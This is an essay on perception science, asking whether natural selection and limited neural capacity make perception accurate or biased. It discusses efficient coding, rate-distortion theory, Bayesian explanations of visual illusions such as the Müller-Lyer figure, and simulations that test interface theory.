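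That result doesn't rule out evolved biases, since the prime might not have activated the bias. The model also suggests that moderate biases are hard to detect, because people can still learn the truth. Suppose a woman looks repeatedly at a stick, and a bias makes 40 percent of her glimpses suggest a snake. Most of her glimpses will still suggest a stick, and if she treats both kinds as equally reliable, she will eventually conclude that it is a stick. She would become convinced that it was a snake only if more than half of her glimpses suggested one.

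A better test would make both errors cost the same, so that choices reveal beliefs. Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett did this in 2009 by paying people equally for correctly predicting hits and misses in a computer foraging game. Participants predicted streaks, although the sequence was as random as coin tosses. But McKay and Efferson point out that every way of guessing coin tosses is equally good, so participants lost nothing by predicting streaks and might not have believed in them. They suggest telling participants that there will be exactly 50 hits and 50 misses. If the first two outcomes are hits, the chance of a third is then 48/98, so predicting another hit lowers expected earnings.

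The same approach could test fear of snakes. Researchers could show people two equally difficult sets of blurred pictures. In one set, a fifth of the pictures would show snakes and the rest sticks. In the other, a fifth would show mushrooms and the rest stones. Participants would know these proportions. For each picture, they would state the probability that it showed a snake, or a mushroom in the second set, and would earn the most on average by answering honestly. In separate rounds, they would choose whether to avoid the object, with misses costing more in some rounds and false alarms costing more in others.

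If unequal costs affect only action, people's stated probabilities should be equally accurate for snakes and mushrooms, and only their choices should change with the costs. If evolution distorted belief, people should overestimate the probability of snakes even though this reduces their earnings, and should keep avoiding too many sticks when false alarms cost more. The constraint McKay and Efferson describe suggests a further test. If people distort their beliefs because they can't weigh probabilities against costs quickly enough, the overestimate should grow when they have less time to answer.

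## What limited capacity does to perception

McKay and Efferson suggested that selection might distort beliefs if some constraint kept accurate ones from evolving. One such constraint is that every animal has limited neurons and energy for perception. An animal that can't represent every distinction might see the world coarsely but accurately, like a map that leaves out small roads, or the shortage might make its perception systematically wrong, like a map with roads in the wrong places.

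### Efficient coding

Fred Attneave in the 1950s and Horace Barlow in 1961 applied Claude Shannon's theory of information to the senses. Barlow proposed that sensory neurons waste as little of their information capacity as possible, an idea now called the efficient coding hypothesis. It predicts that the senses make the finest distinctions among common stimuli.

Suppose a neuron can respond at only four levels and must signal brightnesses between 0 and 80. Half of the brightnesses the animal encounters are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the other half are spread evenly between 10 and 80. If each level spans a range of 20, the lowest level covers 57 percent of the brightnesses encountered and each of the others covers 14 percent. Two brightnesses chosen at random then share a level 39 percent of the time, and the neuron's response doesn't distinguish them. If the levels span 0–5, 5–10,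 10–45 and 45–80 instead, each covers a quarter of the brightnesses encountered, and two share a level only 25 percent of the time. No other arrangement does better, because the chance of sharing a level is lowest when the neuron uses all its levels equally often. Its response also carries more information, 2 bits instead of 1.66. The levels are narrow where brightnesses are common and wide where they are rare, but a brighter input still never produces a lower level.

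In 1981, Simon Laughlin measured how often different contrasts occur in the blowfly's surroundings and recorded how neurons in its eye respond to them. The neurons used each of their response levels almost equally often, which neuroscientists took as the first confirmation of Barlow's idea.

As the four-state example showed, the code that carries the most information isn't always the most useful. The amount of information also doesn't reflect how large the errors are. Park and Pillow (2026), in *Bayesian efficient coding*, reanalyzed Laughlin's data and found that a code that minimizes the average square root of the error matches the neurons' responses much better than one that maximizes information. The typical gap between prediction and measurement was 0.015 for the first code and 0.051 for the second.

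Schaffner, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*, show that the better-fitting code also maximizes reward for an animal that chooses between two options whose reward rises in proportion to contrast. Contrasts within a wide level can differ more in reward, so confusing them loses more. The reward-maximizing code therefore represents rare contrasts more precisely, and common ones less precisely, than a code that minimizes the number of mistakes. If one contrast is eight times as common as another, the mistake-minimizing code has eight times as many levels around the common one, and the reward-maximizing code has four times as many. Schaffner and colleagues call the blowfly result anecdotal because nobody knows how contrast affects a blowfly's fitness.

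### Putting a price on information

Shannon's rate-distortion theory covers any measure of error. It asks for the code that minimizes

E[d(x, y)] + λ I(X; Y).

Here d(x, y) is the loss from treating state x as state y, and E[d(x, y)] is the average loss. I(X; Y) is the mutual information between the world and the percept, in bits, and λ is the weight given to each bit.

The choice of error measure can change which states the best code merges. Suppose that 60 percent of the shapes an antelope sees are termite mounds, 30 percent are bushes and 10 percent are lions, and that each bit carries a penalty of 0.3. In one version, every misidentification has a penalty of 1. In the other, the penalty is 100 for mistaking a lion for something else, 5 for mistaking something else for a lion, and 0.1 for confusing a mound with a bush. When the antelope can't tell two things apart, it treats both as whichever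 gives the lower average penalty.

| What the antelope merges | Bits | Total cost if every mistake costs 1 | Total cost if mistakes cost what they do in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.30 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Lions with mounds | 0.88 | 0.36 | 3.26 |
| Lions with bushes | 0.97 | 0.39 | 1.79 |
| Mounds with bushes | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Everything | 0 | 0.40 | 4.50 |

If all mistakes count equally, the best of these groupings merges lions with mounds, because lions are rare. If more harmful mistakes count more, the best one merges mounds with bushes and keeps lions separate.

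The merged category, like the frog's belief "fly or pellet", isn't false in itself. The antelope makes mistakes only if it sees every such shape as a mound, and then it is wrong about a third of the time.

### Poised perception

Marzen and DeDeo (2017), in *The evolution of lossy compression*, used rate-distortion theory to study how much information an animal needs as its world becomes more complex. Their model world has N equally likely states, and each possible confusion of two states carries a random penalty. They call the smallest of these penalties the minimal confound.

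If an animal tolerates an average error above the minimal confound, the information it needs stops growing as the number of states, N, increases. Suppose that 1% of states are acceptable substitutes for any given state. In a world with 1,000 states, each has about 10 substitutes, and in a world with a million, about 10,000. In both worlds the animal only has to narrow the possibilities to 1% of the states, which takes at most 6.6 bits.

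An animal that wants a smaller average error than the minimal confound has no such substitutes to rely on. In a 2015 preprint of the paper, Marzen and DeDeo show that in a large world it needs at least

(1 − D / d_min) log₂ N

bits, where D is its average error and d_min is the minimal confound. If D is half of d_min, each doubling of the number of states adds at least half a bit.

Marzen and DeDeo conclude that selection should bring perception to the threshold between these regimes. As neurons become more efficient, animals can make fewer errors, and until they reach the threshold, a more complex world doesn't increase the information they need. Once their errors fall below the threshold, every new kind of predator or prey adds to that information, so they do better to accept more error. If the world grows more complex faster than neurons become more efficient, animals should end up barely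 able to make the least important distinctions. Marzen and DeDeo suggest testing this by training people on increasingly difficult distinctions with different rewards. They also expect a harmless species that mimics a toxic one to resemble it about as closely as two toxic species resemble each other.

The prediction depends on the world consisting of separate kinds of things. For a continuous quantity such as distance, if error is measured by its square, every doubling of the range takes one more bit, so the information needed keeps growing whatever level of error is allowed. The model also assigns the penalties for mistakes at random, so a state's harmless substitutes need not resemble it, and the best code can group unlike things together, as interface theory proposes. If similar things usually have similar effects, the same calculation would mostly merge similar things.

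### Why estimates can move away from what is common

Bayesian models usually predict that uncertain perceptions shift toward common values. Vertical and horizontal edges are the most common in natural scenes, so a line tilted slightly from vertical should look closer to vertical than it is. People often see it as more tilted instead. *A Bayesian observer model constrained by efficient coding can explain "anti-Bayesian" percepts* (Wei and Stocker, 2015) explains this error by combining efficient coding with Bayesian inference.

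Suppose the visual system registers tilt on a scale with marks at 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 degrees from vertical. The marks are closest together near vertical, where lines are common, and because the code is efficient, lines fall at each mark about equally often. Noise moves the reading up one mark a quarter of the time and down one mark a quarter of the time. A reading of 6 therefore has a 50 percent chance of coming from a 6-degree line, and a 25 percent chance each of coming from a 3-degree or a 10-degree line. The average is

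0.25 × 3 + 0.50 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 6.25,

and this is the estimate that minimizes the expected squared error. In the same way, a reading of 3 leads to an estimate of 3.25 and a reading of 10 to one of 10.25. A 6-degree line produces all three readings, and its average estimate is 6.5 degrees, half a degree too far from vertical. The observer has used the correct frequencies and made the best possible estimate from each reading, and is still biased.

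*The size-weight illusion and beyond* gives the general formula, in which the bias is proportional to the slope of 1/p(θ)², where p(θ) is how common the value θ is. Estimates move toward rarer values because 1/p(θ)² is larger for them. This holds when the noise is inside the observer. *An efficient Bayesian observer model of attractive and repulsive temporal context effects* explains that if the stimulus itself is blurred, the model predicts the usual attraction toward common values. According to *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (2025), researchers have reported bias away from expectations in judgments of orientation, weight and direction of motion.

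The account assumes that the code matches the current frequencies, and recent results disagree about how quickly it adjusts. *Adaptation optimizes sensory encoding for future stimuli* found that people who looked at one stimulus for a long time reallocated their coding accuracy, and interprets this as preparation for the next likely input. But *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) found that people judging probabilities learned new frequencies while keeping their old code. The values they saw clustered around two peaks, and their estimates were pulled toward the peaks, whereas an adapted code should have pushed them away. An animal with such a code would be adapted to its past environment.

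### Does payoff or information shape the code?

Schaffner and colleagues tested whether human vision adjusts to payoffs or only to how often stimuli appear. Participants saw two striped patches for 0.6 seconds and had to choose the one closer to 45 degrees. Nearly vertical and nearly horizontal patches appeared most often. Under one payment scheme, every correct choice earned 15 Swiss francs. Under the other, the payment depended on the patch chosen, rising from 1 franc for a vertical or horizontal patch to 46 francs for a fully diagonal one. The analysis included 86 people, 25 trained under both schemes and 61 under only one.

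The theory predicts that proportional payment will move precision from the common vertical and horizontal patches to the rare diagonal ones. Schaffner and colleagues found this pattern, with accuracy on diagonal patches improving more under proportional payment than under fixed payment. To measure the shift, they modeled precision as

J(s) = k f(s)^q,

where f(s) is how common the orientation s is, k is the total capacity and q is how strongly precision follows frequency. Their theory gives q = 2 for a code that minimizes mistakes and 4/3 for one that maximizes reward, a difference of 0.67. By the end of training, q was 0.38 lower under proportional payment than under fixed payment, so it moved in the predicted direction by a little over half the predicted amount. Under proportional payment k didn't change, so people had redistributed their precision without gaining any overall.

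Participants also rotated a patch to match one they had just seen. After training with proportional payment, their answers varied less for diagonal patches and more for vertical and horizontal ones. In the group that trained at only some screen positions, these changes appeared only at those positions. They therefore probably occurred early in the visual system, where neurons respond to particular locations, rather than in later decisions about what to choose. The evidence is modest, since the analysis left about a 4 percent chance that each change went in the opposite direction.

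A simulation suggests why early vision would have to change. Schaffner and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to choose accurately, froze its sensory layers and retrained the rest to maximize reward. The network earned less reward than one trained for reward from the start, no matter how large the later layers were, because those layers couldn't recover information that the sensory layers had discarded. When the sensory layers could change too, the difference disappeared.

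The experiment shows that payoffs can affect where perception is precise, but not that they scramble what people see. Both codes keep orientations in order and are more precise for the common ones. Schaffner and colleagues also considered a payoff that is highest for a middle amount, as it might be for salt in food. An animal can perceive amounts in their proper order, like the creature that sees three shades of gray, and choose the one closest to the ideal. The best code is then slightly less precise around the ideal, because options there are worth about the same. Unlike an animal that perceives only how good the food is, this one can also tell whether there is too much salt or too little.

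Other evidence favors codes that maximize information. *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* (2016) found them far more consistent with the data than codes that optimize discrimination. Schaffner and colleagues suggest that the perception of orientation may normally maximize information, because in everyday life people use orientation to find their way and it rarely signals a reward.

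### Rational inattention

In 2003 the economist Christopher Sims proposed a theory of rational inattention, in which people choose what to attend to by maximizing expected payoff minus a penalty for the information they use. This is the rate-distortion problem again, with lost payoff as the error. Someone who rarely checks prices may be acting sensibly if no important decision depends on them.

The theory makes exact predictions when the price is proportional to mutual information. Suppose someone has to say which of two equally likely states holds and earns v for a correct answer. The probability of answering correctly should be

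e^(v/λ) / (1 + e^(v/λ)).

The theory implies that if a prize of 5 produces 75 percent correct answers, a prize of 10 should produce 90 percent and a prize of 15 should produce 96 percent. It also implies that, for the same prize, telling whether 49 or 51 of 100 balls are red should be no harder than telling whether 10 or 90 are, because mutual information doesn't depend on how similar the states look.

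In a 2023 study, Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh tested the theory with displays of 100 red and blue balls. Participants chose how long to look. They were more attentive when the stakes were higher, as the theory predicts, but the results were inconsistent with a penalty on attention proportional to mutual information. A model in which some displays are harder to tell apart than others fitted better, so attention depends on how similar things look as well as on the stakes.

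*Rational inattention in mice* combines this theory with efficient coding and includes limits in both the senses and the later circuits that make decisions. Its model predicts that the best allocation of precision changes with the rewards, even when the frequencies of stimuli stay the same.

### The errors that scarcity explains

Limited capacity readily explains why animals miss differences that rarely matter, perceive rare stimuli imprecisely, and can make estimates that are biased away from common values. These errors should shrink when the observer has more information. In Schaffner and colleagues' model, for example, greater total capacity reduces the bias and variability of estimates.

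*Repulsion from the Prior* (2017) sets out why limited capacity doesn't by itself explain a bias in the same direction everywhere. If an observer knows the true frequencies and always reports the average of the posterior, the average of its reports over everything it meets must equal the true average. If some values look too large, others must look too small. So a shortage of neurons could make an animal hear some sounds as closer than they are, but it could not make every sound seem closer. A general bias toward overestimating danger would need another cause, such as unequal costs of error or wrong assumptions about how common different distances are.

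Even a bias that fits a model of limited capacity may not be perceptual. When people judge the direction they are moving in, their errors depend on the range of answers they can give. *A linear perception-action mapping accounts for response range-dependent biases in heading estimation* attributes this part of the error to the step from percept to response rather than to perception itself. Earlier Bayesian models of the task had left that step out.

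## What visual illusions show

Someone who misjudges a direction of movement may have seen it correctly and only responded wrongly. Many visual illusions leave less room for this doubt, because people can look as long as they like and confirm the error with a ruler. Researchers still disagree about what the error shows about perception.

Hoffman thinks perception never resembles the world, so he can't distinguish illusions from other percepts by their mismatch with a ruler's measurements. On his interface theory, an illusion can only be a percept that leads to unhelpful action. Bayesian vision scientists treat most illusions as good guesses in unusual cases. They follow the 19th-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, who held that we see our best guess about what is there, given sensory evidence and past experience.

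The psychologist Brian Rogers objects to the word "illusion," arguing that people often apply it after comparing a percept with the wrong physical measurement. Suppose a gray patch in shadow looks paler than one in sunlight, though a light meter shows that both send the same amount of light to the eye. The observer is right about the surfaces, because a surface in shadow has to be paler to send as much light as one in the sun. The difference seems to be an illusion only when it is compared with the meter reading, which measures the light coming from each patch rather than the shade of its surface.

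These views need not compete over every illusion, since different illusions may have different causes.

### One assumption about speed

Faint gray stripes seem to move more slowly than bold ones moving at the same speed. This may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, explain the effect with two assumptions: the eye's measurements are noisy, and slow movements are more common than fast ones. They express the second as a bell-shaped prior centered on no movement at all. For a single set of stripes, their formula reduces to

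perceived speed = true speed × E / (E + 1),

where E is the strength of the evidence relative to the prior, and increases with the square of the contrast. If E is 100 for bold stripes, people should see them move at 99 percent of their true speed. Stripes with a tenth of the contrast have an E of 1, so they should seem to move at half their true speed.

The same prior for slow movement also predicts errors in perceived direction. When a straight edge moves, we can see only the movement at right angles to it, because sliding along its own length changes nothing in view. To work out how a whole shape is moving, the visual system must combine information from edges that point in different directions. The sides of a narrow rhombus point in nearly the same direction, so they provide little evidence of movement along its length. If the contrast is low, the prior overrides this evidence, and a rhombus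 that leans to one side and moves horizontally seems to move diagonally.

The table applies the model to a rhombus that leans at 45 degrees and moves horizontally. Each pair of sides provides the same evidence as the stripes above. The sides of the narrow rhombus differ in direction by 30 degrees and those of the fat one by 80.

| Rhombus | Contrast | Error in perceived direction | Perceived speed as a share of true speed |
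|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | High | 2° | 96% |
| Narrow | Low | 35° | 47% |
| Fat | High | less than 1° | 99% |
| Fat | Low | 5° | 50% |

Weiss and colleagues found errors of this kind when they showed three people low-contrast rhombuses ranging from narrow to fat. The perceived direction of motion shifted from diagonal toward horizontal as the shapes got fatter. The model has one adjustable number, the ratio of the noise to the spread of the prior, and no value of it predicts that people will see narrow rhombuses more accurately than fat ones. The model also reproduced earlier results, including an experiment in which faint slanted lines moving down appeared to move up.

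The slow-speed prior predicts several illusions, so it is stronger evidence that they are good guesses than a prior invented to explain just one would be. However, Weiss and colleagues adjusted the ratio separately for each experiment. They also needed an extra step in the model to match exactly how perceived speed changes with contrast, and they had no direct evidence that slow movements are more common. Stocker and Simoncelli (2006) later used people's judgments of speed to infer the prior they seem to use, but this doesn't show how often each speed occurs. People may instead rely on a relationship between speed and contrast in natural images, in which case the percept would still be a good guess, but for a different reason.

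Hoffman and Singh (2012) keep the Bayesian calculation but reinterpret it as estimating expected fitness instead of truth. The motion errors don't fit a simple version of this idea well. If perception exaggerated whatever is most dangerous to miss, as it seems to with approaching sounds, we might expect an animal running through mist to look faster than it is, not slower. The motion errors are still errors despite Rogers's objection, because the stripes have a definite speed and people misjudge it.

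### Lines with fins

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, fins that fold back over a line make it look shorter, and fins that spread beyond its ends make it look longer. Richard Gregory proposed in 1963 that the fins look like corners. On his account, spreading fins resemble the far corner of a room, so the visual system treats the line as farther away and therefore longer. But the illusion persists in versions that don't resemble corners, such as one with boxes in place of fins.

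Howe and Purves (2005), in *The Müller-Lyer illusion explained by the statistics of image-source relationships*, used images of natural scenes that record the distance to every point. They worked out which physical arrangements could have produced patterns like the Müller-Lyer figures and how probable each was. They report that these probabilities correctly predict the illusion and its main variants. Howe, Yang and Purves (2005), in *The Poggendorff illusion explained by natural scene geometry*, used similar data to explain why the two halves of an interrupted slanting line seem misaligned.

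Blessing and Svetlik (2007), in *How the Statistical Structure of the Environment Affects Perception*, tested whether natural scenes also predict the strength of each variant of the Müller-Lyer illusion. Forty students adjusted a plain line to match the length of each figure. The researchers compared the size of the illusion with how much the distribution of lengths in natural scenes differs between the two fin directions.

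| Variant | Size of the illusion, as a share of line length | Difference between the two distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25% | 7% |
| Fins without a line | 23% | 3% |
| Boxes | 14% | 4% |
| Dots | 9% | 1% |

Predictions based on the scenes correctly identify the strongest and weakest of the four illusion variants but reverse the order of the middle two. With only four variants, this is modest support.

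According to *The Müller-Lyer Illusion in Ant Foraging*, a blind man also experienced the illusion, presumably by touch, though he could never have learned how images relate to scenes. Natural selection might have built in some of that knowledge, but it is unclear why knowledge about images would affect touch. A study in *The 15th Asia-Pacific Conference on Vision (APCV), 2019* found that budgerigars and pigeons also make the error in the same direction as humans.

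Artificial systems can show whether the Müller-Lyer illusion requires knowledge of scenes. In *The Müller-Lyer Illusion in a Computational Model of Biological Object Recognition*, Zeman, Obst and colleagues (2013) trained a model of the brain's object-recognition pathway to sort lines as short or long with over 90 percent accuracy. The model was also biased by the illusion, and *Complex cells decrease errors for the Müller-Lyer illusion* reports that the bias was greater with sharper fins, as it is in people. Judging the length of lines on a flat image doesn't require inferring depth, so the illusion may come from the way a visual system combines nearby features. People might still have the illusion for a different reason.

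Models that answer questions about pictures in words are harder to test, because the text they learned from describes famous illusions. In 2024 the psychologist Tomer Ullman gave such models pictures that resembled these illusions but contained none, such as lines that look crooked because they are crooked. Many of the models called them illusions. So if a model answers that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal, it may have recognized the figure without comparing the lengths. Researchers can check by changing the true lengths and asking which line is longer.

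### Purves's empirical theory

The neuroscientist Dale Purves concludes from illusions that vision doesn't recover physical properties at all, a stronger claim than Bayesian vision scientists make. A surface that reflects 20 percent of a light of strength 100 sends the eye as much light as one that reflects 50 percent of a light of strength 40. A Bayesian observer chooses between these possibilities based on how common different surfaces and lights are. In *Perception and Reality*, Purves, Morgenstern and Wojtach (2015) object that no animal could learn these frequencies, because animals encounter surfaces and lights only through ambiguous images. They conclude that evolution and learning have instead linked image patterns to percepts according to how often the patterns occur and which responses succeeded.

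On this theory, how light a patch looks depends on how its brightness ranks among the patches that occur in similar surroundings. Neighboring points in natural images tend to be about equally bright, so a medium-gray patch might be brighter than 90 percent of the patches that occur in dark surroundings, but only 30 percent of those in bright surroundings. The theory therefore correctly predicts that the patch looks lighter against a dark background.

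The argument that animals can't acquire the frequencies is weak. Selection could fit a visual system to the frequencies of surfaces and lights just as it fits a plant lineage's seeds to the frequency of wet years, without any plant measuring the weather. *The Nature of Illusions* raises the further objection that someone running through a dense forest needs to know accurately where the trees are. Purves and colleagues can reply that the runner needs only percepts that produce the right movements, but percepts that reliably do this must carry information about where the trees are. Even a ranking preserves some of the world's structure, because it keeps the order of brightness within each kind of surroundings.

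The Müller-Lyer illusion is a test of the ranking rule. According to Blessing and Svetlik's summary of the scene data, short lengths are more common with the fins that make a line look shorter. If percepts shift toward common values, as in the simplest Bayesian models, those fins should make a line look shorter, though efficient coding can reverse this shift. The ranking rule predicts the opposite. If most lines with those fins are short, a medium line ranks high among them and should look long. Either the summary leaves out something important, or the ranking rule doesn't explain this illusion.

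Blessing and Svetlik then changed the frequencies by having participants judge 200 pairs of figures. For one group, the line with folded-back fins, which normally looks shorter, was actually longer in 70 percent of the pairs. That group's illusion fell from 23.6 to 20.1 percent, while the illusion rose slightly, from 22.5 to 23.4 percent, in a group that saw the usual pattern. We would expect this change if percepts shift toward common values, whereas the ranking rule predicts the reverse. But participants were told when they were wrong, so they may have learned to correct their answers without seeing the lines differently. The researchers also excluded eight people from the first group for inaccuracy and only one from the second.

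The Bayesian account also predicts that errors caused by the prior shrink when people look longer, because they get more evidence. In experiments with two overlapping sets of moving stripes, people misjudged the direction of motion more when they saw the stripes only briefly. A ranking based on frequency alone does not predict this difference.

A more direct experiment would keep the images the same and change what causes them. In one virtual world, dark surroundings would usually be in shadow, and in another, they would usually be painted dark. Participants would learn which world they were in from other cues, such as the position of the lamps, without being rewarded for any judgment of lightness. A Bayesian observer should see a gray patch in dark surroundings as paler in the first world than in the second. If perception depends only on how often image patterns occur and on past success,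 the patch should look the same in both.

### The beetle and the bottle

Gwynne and Rentz's *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983) describes male Australian jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) recounts how the two biologists put four bottles on open ground and saw six males mount them. The males stayed until the biologists removed them, one of them even while ants bit its genitals. The bottles were large and golden brown, like female beetles, and had small bumps near the base that resembled the females' dimples. According to KUNC, the males lost interest after manufacturers made the glass smooth, which suggests that the bumps mattered, though this was not an experiment.

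Hoffman uses the beetle to show that perception can guide behavior successfully without revealing the truth. The male evidently recognizes females by features that other objects can share. But the bottle really is large, brown and bumpy, so the beetle may see these features correctly. Its mistake is to treat anything with them as a female, just as Stich's toad treats any small thing that moves past as food.

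Like the toad's rule, the beetle's rule was reliable where the animal evolved. If bottles came to outnumber females by nine to one, the same rule would be right 10 percent of the time. The failure therefore shows which features the beetle relies on, but not that the beetle was usually wrong before there were bottles.

Male beetles' attempts to mate with beer bottles show that selection need not produce a representation that works in new conditions. Selection could have removed the error only if bottles, or something like them, had been common for many generations and males that ignored them had left more offspring. Even then, the pressure might have been weak. In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, a biologist explains that an occasional mating error does males little harm because sperm takes little energy to produce, though ants made this error more dangerous by dragging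 males off the bottles.

The drawings that psychologists use are also unusual objects. If the Müller-Lyer illusion comes from a rule that works well in natural scenes, we can learn about that rule from the illusion, just as we can learn about the beetle's rule from the bottle. This defense doesn't apply to errors that people make in ordinary surroundings.

### Errors that sharpen discrimination

*Perceptual Precision*, by the philosopher Adrienne Prettyman, collects errors of this kind and argues that some are helpful. People overestimate the steepness of hills seen from below, underestimate distances along the ground, and misjudge how far downward they are looking. The last two errors may be connected. For someone whose eyes are 1.6 meters above flat ground, a point 10 meters away is 9.1 degrees below the horizon. If she perceives this angle as 50% larger, at 13.6 degrees, the point should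 seem only 6.6 meters away.

Frank Durgin and Zhi Li suggest that the visual system exaggerates differences among the angles that people use most, so that it can tell them apart more finely. Prettyman acknowledges that their experiment didn't test whether exaggerating slopes makes people more sensitive to them. People may also see slopes and distances correctly but misreport them. Prettyman replies that people make similar errors in tasks that don't require verbal estimates, such as matching one length to another.

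There is better evidence that illusions of motion can be useful. In 2007, Durgin and Krista Gigone had people wear a display showing a virtual hallway whose spotted walls moved past them. When they walked, the walls seemed to move about 50 centimeters per second more slowly than when they stood still. Walking also made them better at telling apart speeds close to walking speed.

Durgin and Gigone's explanation is that subtracting the same amount from every speed makes the differences between them proportionally larger. If the walls move at 150 and then 160 centimeters per second, the second speed is 7 percent faster. Subtracting 50 from each leaves 100 and 110, a difference of 10 percent. But subtraction adds no information, since adding the same amount back would undo it. It helps only if later stages of processing add noise that grows with the size of the signal, so that smaller signals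 lose less. The benefit therefore comes from how the brain carries the information, not from the error itself. If the brain added the 50 back after the comparison, it could have both the finer discrimination and the correct speed.

These distortions also preserve order. The faster wall still looks faster to the walker, and a steep hill should still look steeper than a gentle one seen from the same place. The distortions are therefore evidence against the view that selection favors perceiving exact magnitudes, but not against the view that it favors preserving structure.

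Prettyman proposes defining illusions as percepts that don't help us tell things apart, rather than as inaccurate percepts. On her definition, the walker has no illusion, but someone looking at the Müller-Lyer lines does. But a single percept can't be precise or imprecise in her sense, since telling things apart involves comparing several percepts. The visual process that misjudges lines with fins might also make us good at judging other shapes. To classify the Müller-Lyer effect, we would have to know how well the same process performs on everything else we look at.

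## Whether serving many goals forces perception to be accurate

Prettyman's proposal implies that we can't judge a visual process by one task, because it serves many others. Critics of interface theory make a similar point about evolution. In 2015 the vision scientist Barton Anderson applied it to homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps quantities such as salt within safe limits. The payoff of salt rises to a peak and then falls as the amount increases. An animal that perceived only payoff would perceive "bad" both when it had too little salt and when it had too much, so it wouldn't know whether to look for salt or water. Anderson concluded that perception should follow the amount of salt, and only the animal's preference should rise and fall with the payoff.

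Hoffman could answer that an animal can try a remedy and notice whether it feels better. Bacteria find food in roughly this way, by swimming and checking whether its concentration rises. But an animal that guesses will choose wrong half the time, and one already short of water may not survive a meal of salt. Anderson's case also involves more than one payoff function, because eating salt and drinking water are different acts. To perceive which would help, an animal has to tell too little salt from too much.

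In 2019 the philosopher Manolo Martínez published a family of counterexamples to interface theory. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues describe them as cases where information is useful only when an organism combines several signals. Salt can illustrate this too. Suppose an animal has too little salt half the time and too much the other half, and half of its foods are salty. It gains 1 point by eating a food that corrects the imbalance and loses 1 by eating a food that worsens it. Salty and bland foods are then both worth 0 on average, so an animal that perceived only each food's average payoff couldn't tell them apart. An animal that perceived both its need and the food's saltiness, and ate only when they matched, would gain an average of 0.5 points per food it found. Interface theory could still explain this animal if salty food looked good to it when it needed salt and bad when it didn't.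 Whether the example counts against the theory therefore depends on whether perception changes with an animal's needs.

### Evolving with many tasks

Berke and colleagues simulated the evolution of perception when it can't change in this way. In their simulated world, a resource comes in 11 amounts, and a perceptual strategy colors each amount red or green. A simulation starts with 1,000 agents with random strategies. In each generation, the agents make 100 choices, each among 2 to 11 of the amounts. An agent works out which color has the higher average payoff for the current task and takes a resource of that color. Agents reproduce in proportion to their total payoff, and each of the 11 color assignments in an offspring's strategy has a 0.1 percent chance of switching.

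Each task is a payoff function with a single peak somewhere along the scale. Berke and colleagues left out functions that only rise or only fall, because those favor order-preserving perception automatically. They called a strategy veridical if it uses one color for all amounts below a single boundary and the other color for all amounts above it. They tested nine different numbers of tasks, running 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each.

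With one task, the most common strategy at the end was veridical in 8 percent of simulations, mostly because the payoff happened to be highest near one end of the scale. This rose to 12 percent with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97 percent with 2,000. At 2,000 tasks, 82 percent of all agents divided the scale as evenly as possible, with five amounts in one group and six in the other.

No agent performed 2,000 tasks, since each generation made only 100 choices. The effect probably comes from where the peaks lie. With one task, the best strategy picks out the amounts around that task's peak. With a large random set of tasks, peaks lie all along the scale, and a boundary near the middle does best on average.

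In another set of simulations, Berke and colleagues used only two tasks and varied how much the tasks' payoff functions overlapped. When the functions were almost identical, 90 percent of simulations produced interface strategies. When they overlapped by about half, 91 percent produced veridical strategies, and when they overlapped by about a tenth, all of them did. Two very different tasks can therefore have the same effect as many random ones.

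This result depends on payoffs having a single peak. Suppose a creature lays its eggs where the amount is medium and hides from predators where it is very small or very large. The two payoff functions barely overlap, but a scrambled grouping that shows medium amounts in one color and both extremes in another serves both tasks perfectly. Two tasks favor an ordered grouping only if they divide the world differently, which tasks with very different payoffs may not do.

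The simulations also assume that similar amounts have similar payoffs. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that if payoffs varied unpredictably with the amount, no strategy would have an advantage, and they expect all strategies would be equally common. They defend the assumption by asking why an animal would perceive a quantity that had no regular connection with its fitness.

Their agents also always know the current payoff function. An agent sees only two colors, so it needs to know only which is better for each task, but it would have to inherit or learn this separately for every task. The simulations don't include the mistakes it would make while learning.

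Berke and colleagues conclude that human perception is probably highly veridical. They have good evidence that selection favors perception that preserves order, since only about 1 percent of the 2,048 possible strategies are veridical and random mutations usually destroy that property. But the winning agents see only "less" and "more", so they miss most of the distinctions in their world.

### Whether goals change what an animal perceives

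A defender of interface theory could say that perception reflects an average of all an animal's payoff functions. Berke and colleagues reply that fitness depends on the payoff at the moment of acting. Suppose the frog gains 10 by laying eggs in either brackish pool, and 10 by feeding in the fresh one. Averaged over the two tasks, the fresh pool and both brackish pools are worth 5 each, and the salt pool is worth 0. A frog that saw only these averages would avoid the salt pool but would not know where to lay eggs and where to feed.

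The defender could also say that the frog has two interfaces, one for laying and one for feeding, and switches between them. Berke and colleagues think the human visual system can't switch in this way because it is cognitively impenetrable, meaning that a person's goals and beliefs don't change what they see. Their main example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines still look unequal to people who know they are the same length.

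Many studies have reported that goals and physical states affect vision. In 1999 Mukul Bhalla and Dennis Proffitt reported that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks. Frank Durgin and colleagues found in 2009 that the effect disappeared when they gave participants another explanation for the backpack, which suggests that people had guessed what the experimenters expected. Other apparent effects came from differences in the images, or from changes in memory or judgment rather than in sight. Berke and colleagues accept that impenetrability is still controversial, and say that their argument depends on it.

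Perception can also change slowly, as it did when Schaffner and colleagues trained people with different rewards. Dalla Riva treats attention and similar adjustments as partial switching between ways of perceiving, which reduces the number of tasks each one has to serve.

Even if an animal's perception switched completely with its goals, accurate information would remain somewhere in the animal. A frog that sees fresh and salt water as the same when laying eggs, but as different when feeding, needs sense organs that respond differently to the two, unless the sense organs themselves change with its goals. Switching could therefore save interface theory as an account of what the frog experiences, but the frog's nervous system would still have to keep the distinctions that each task requires.

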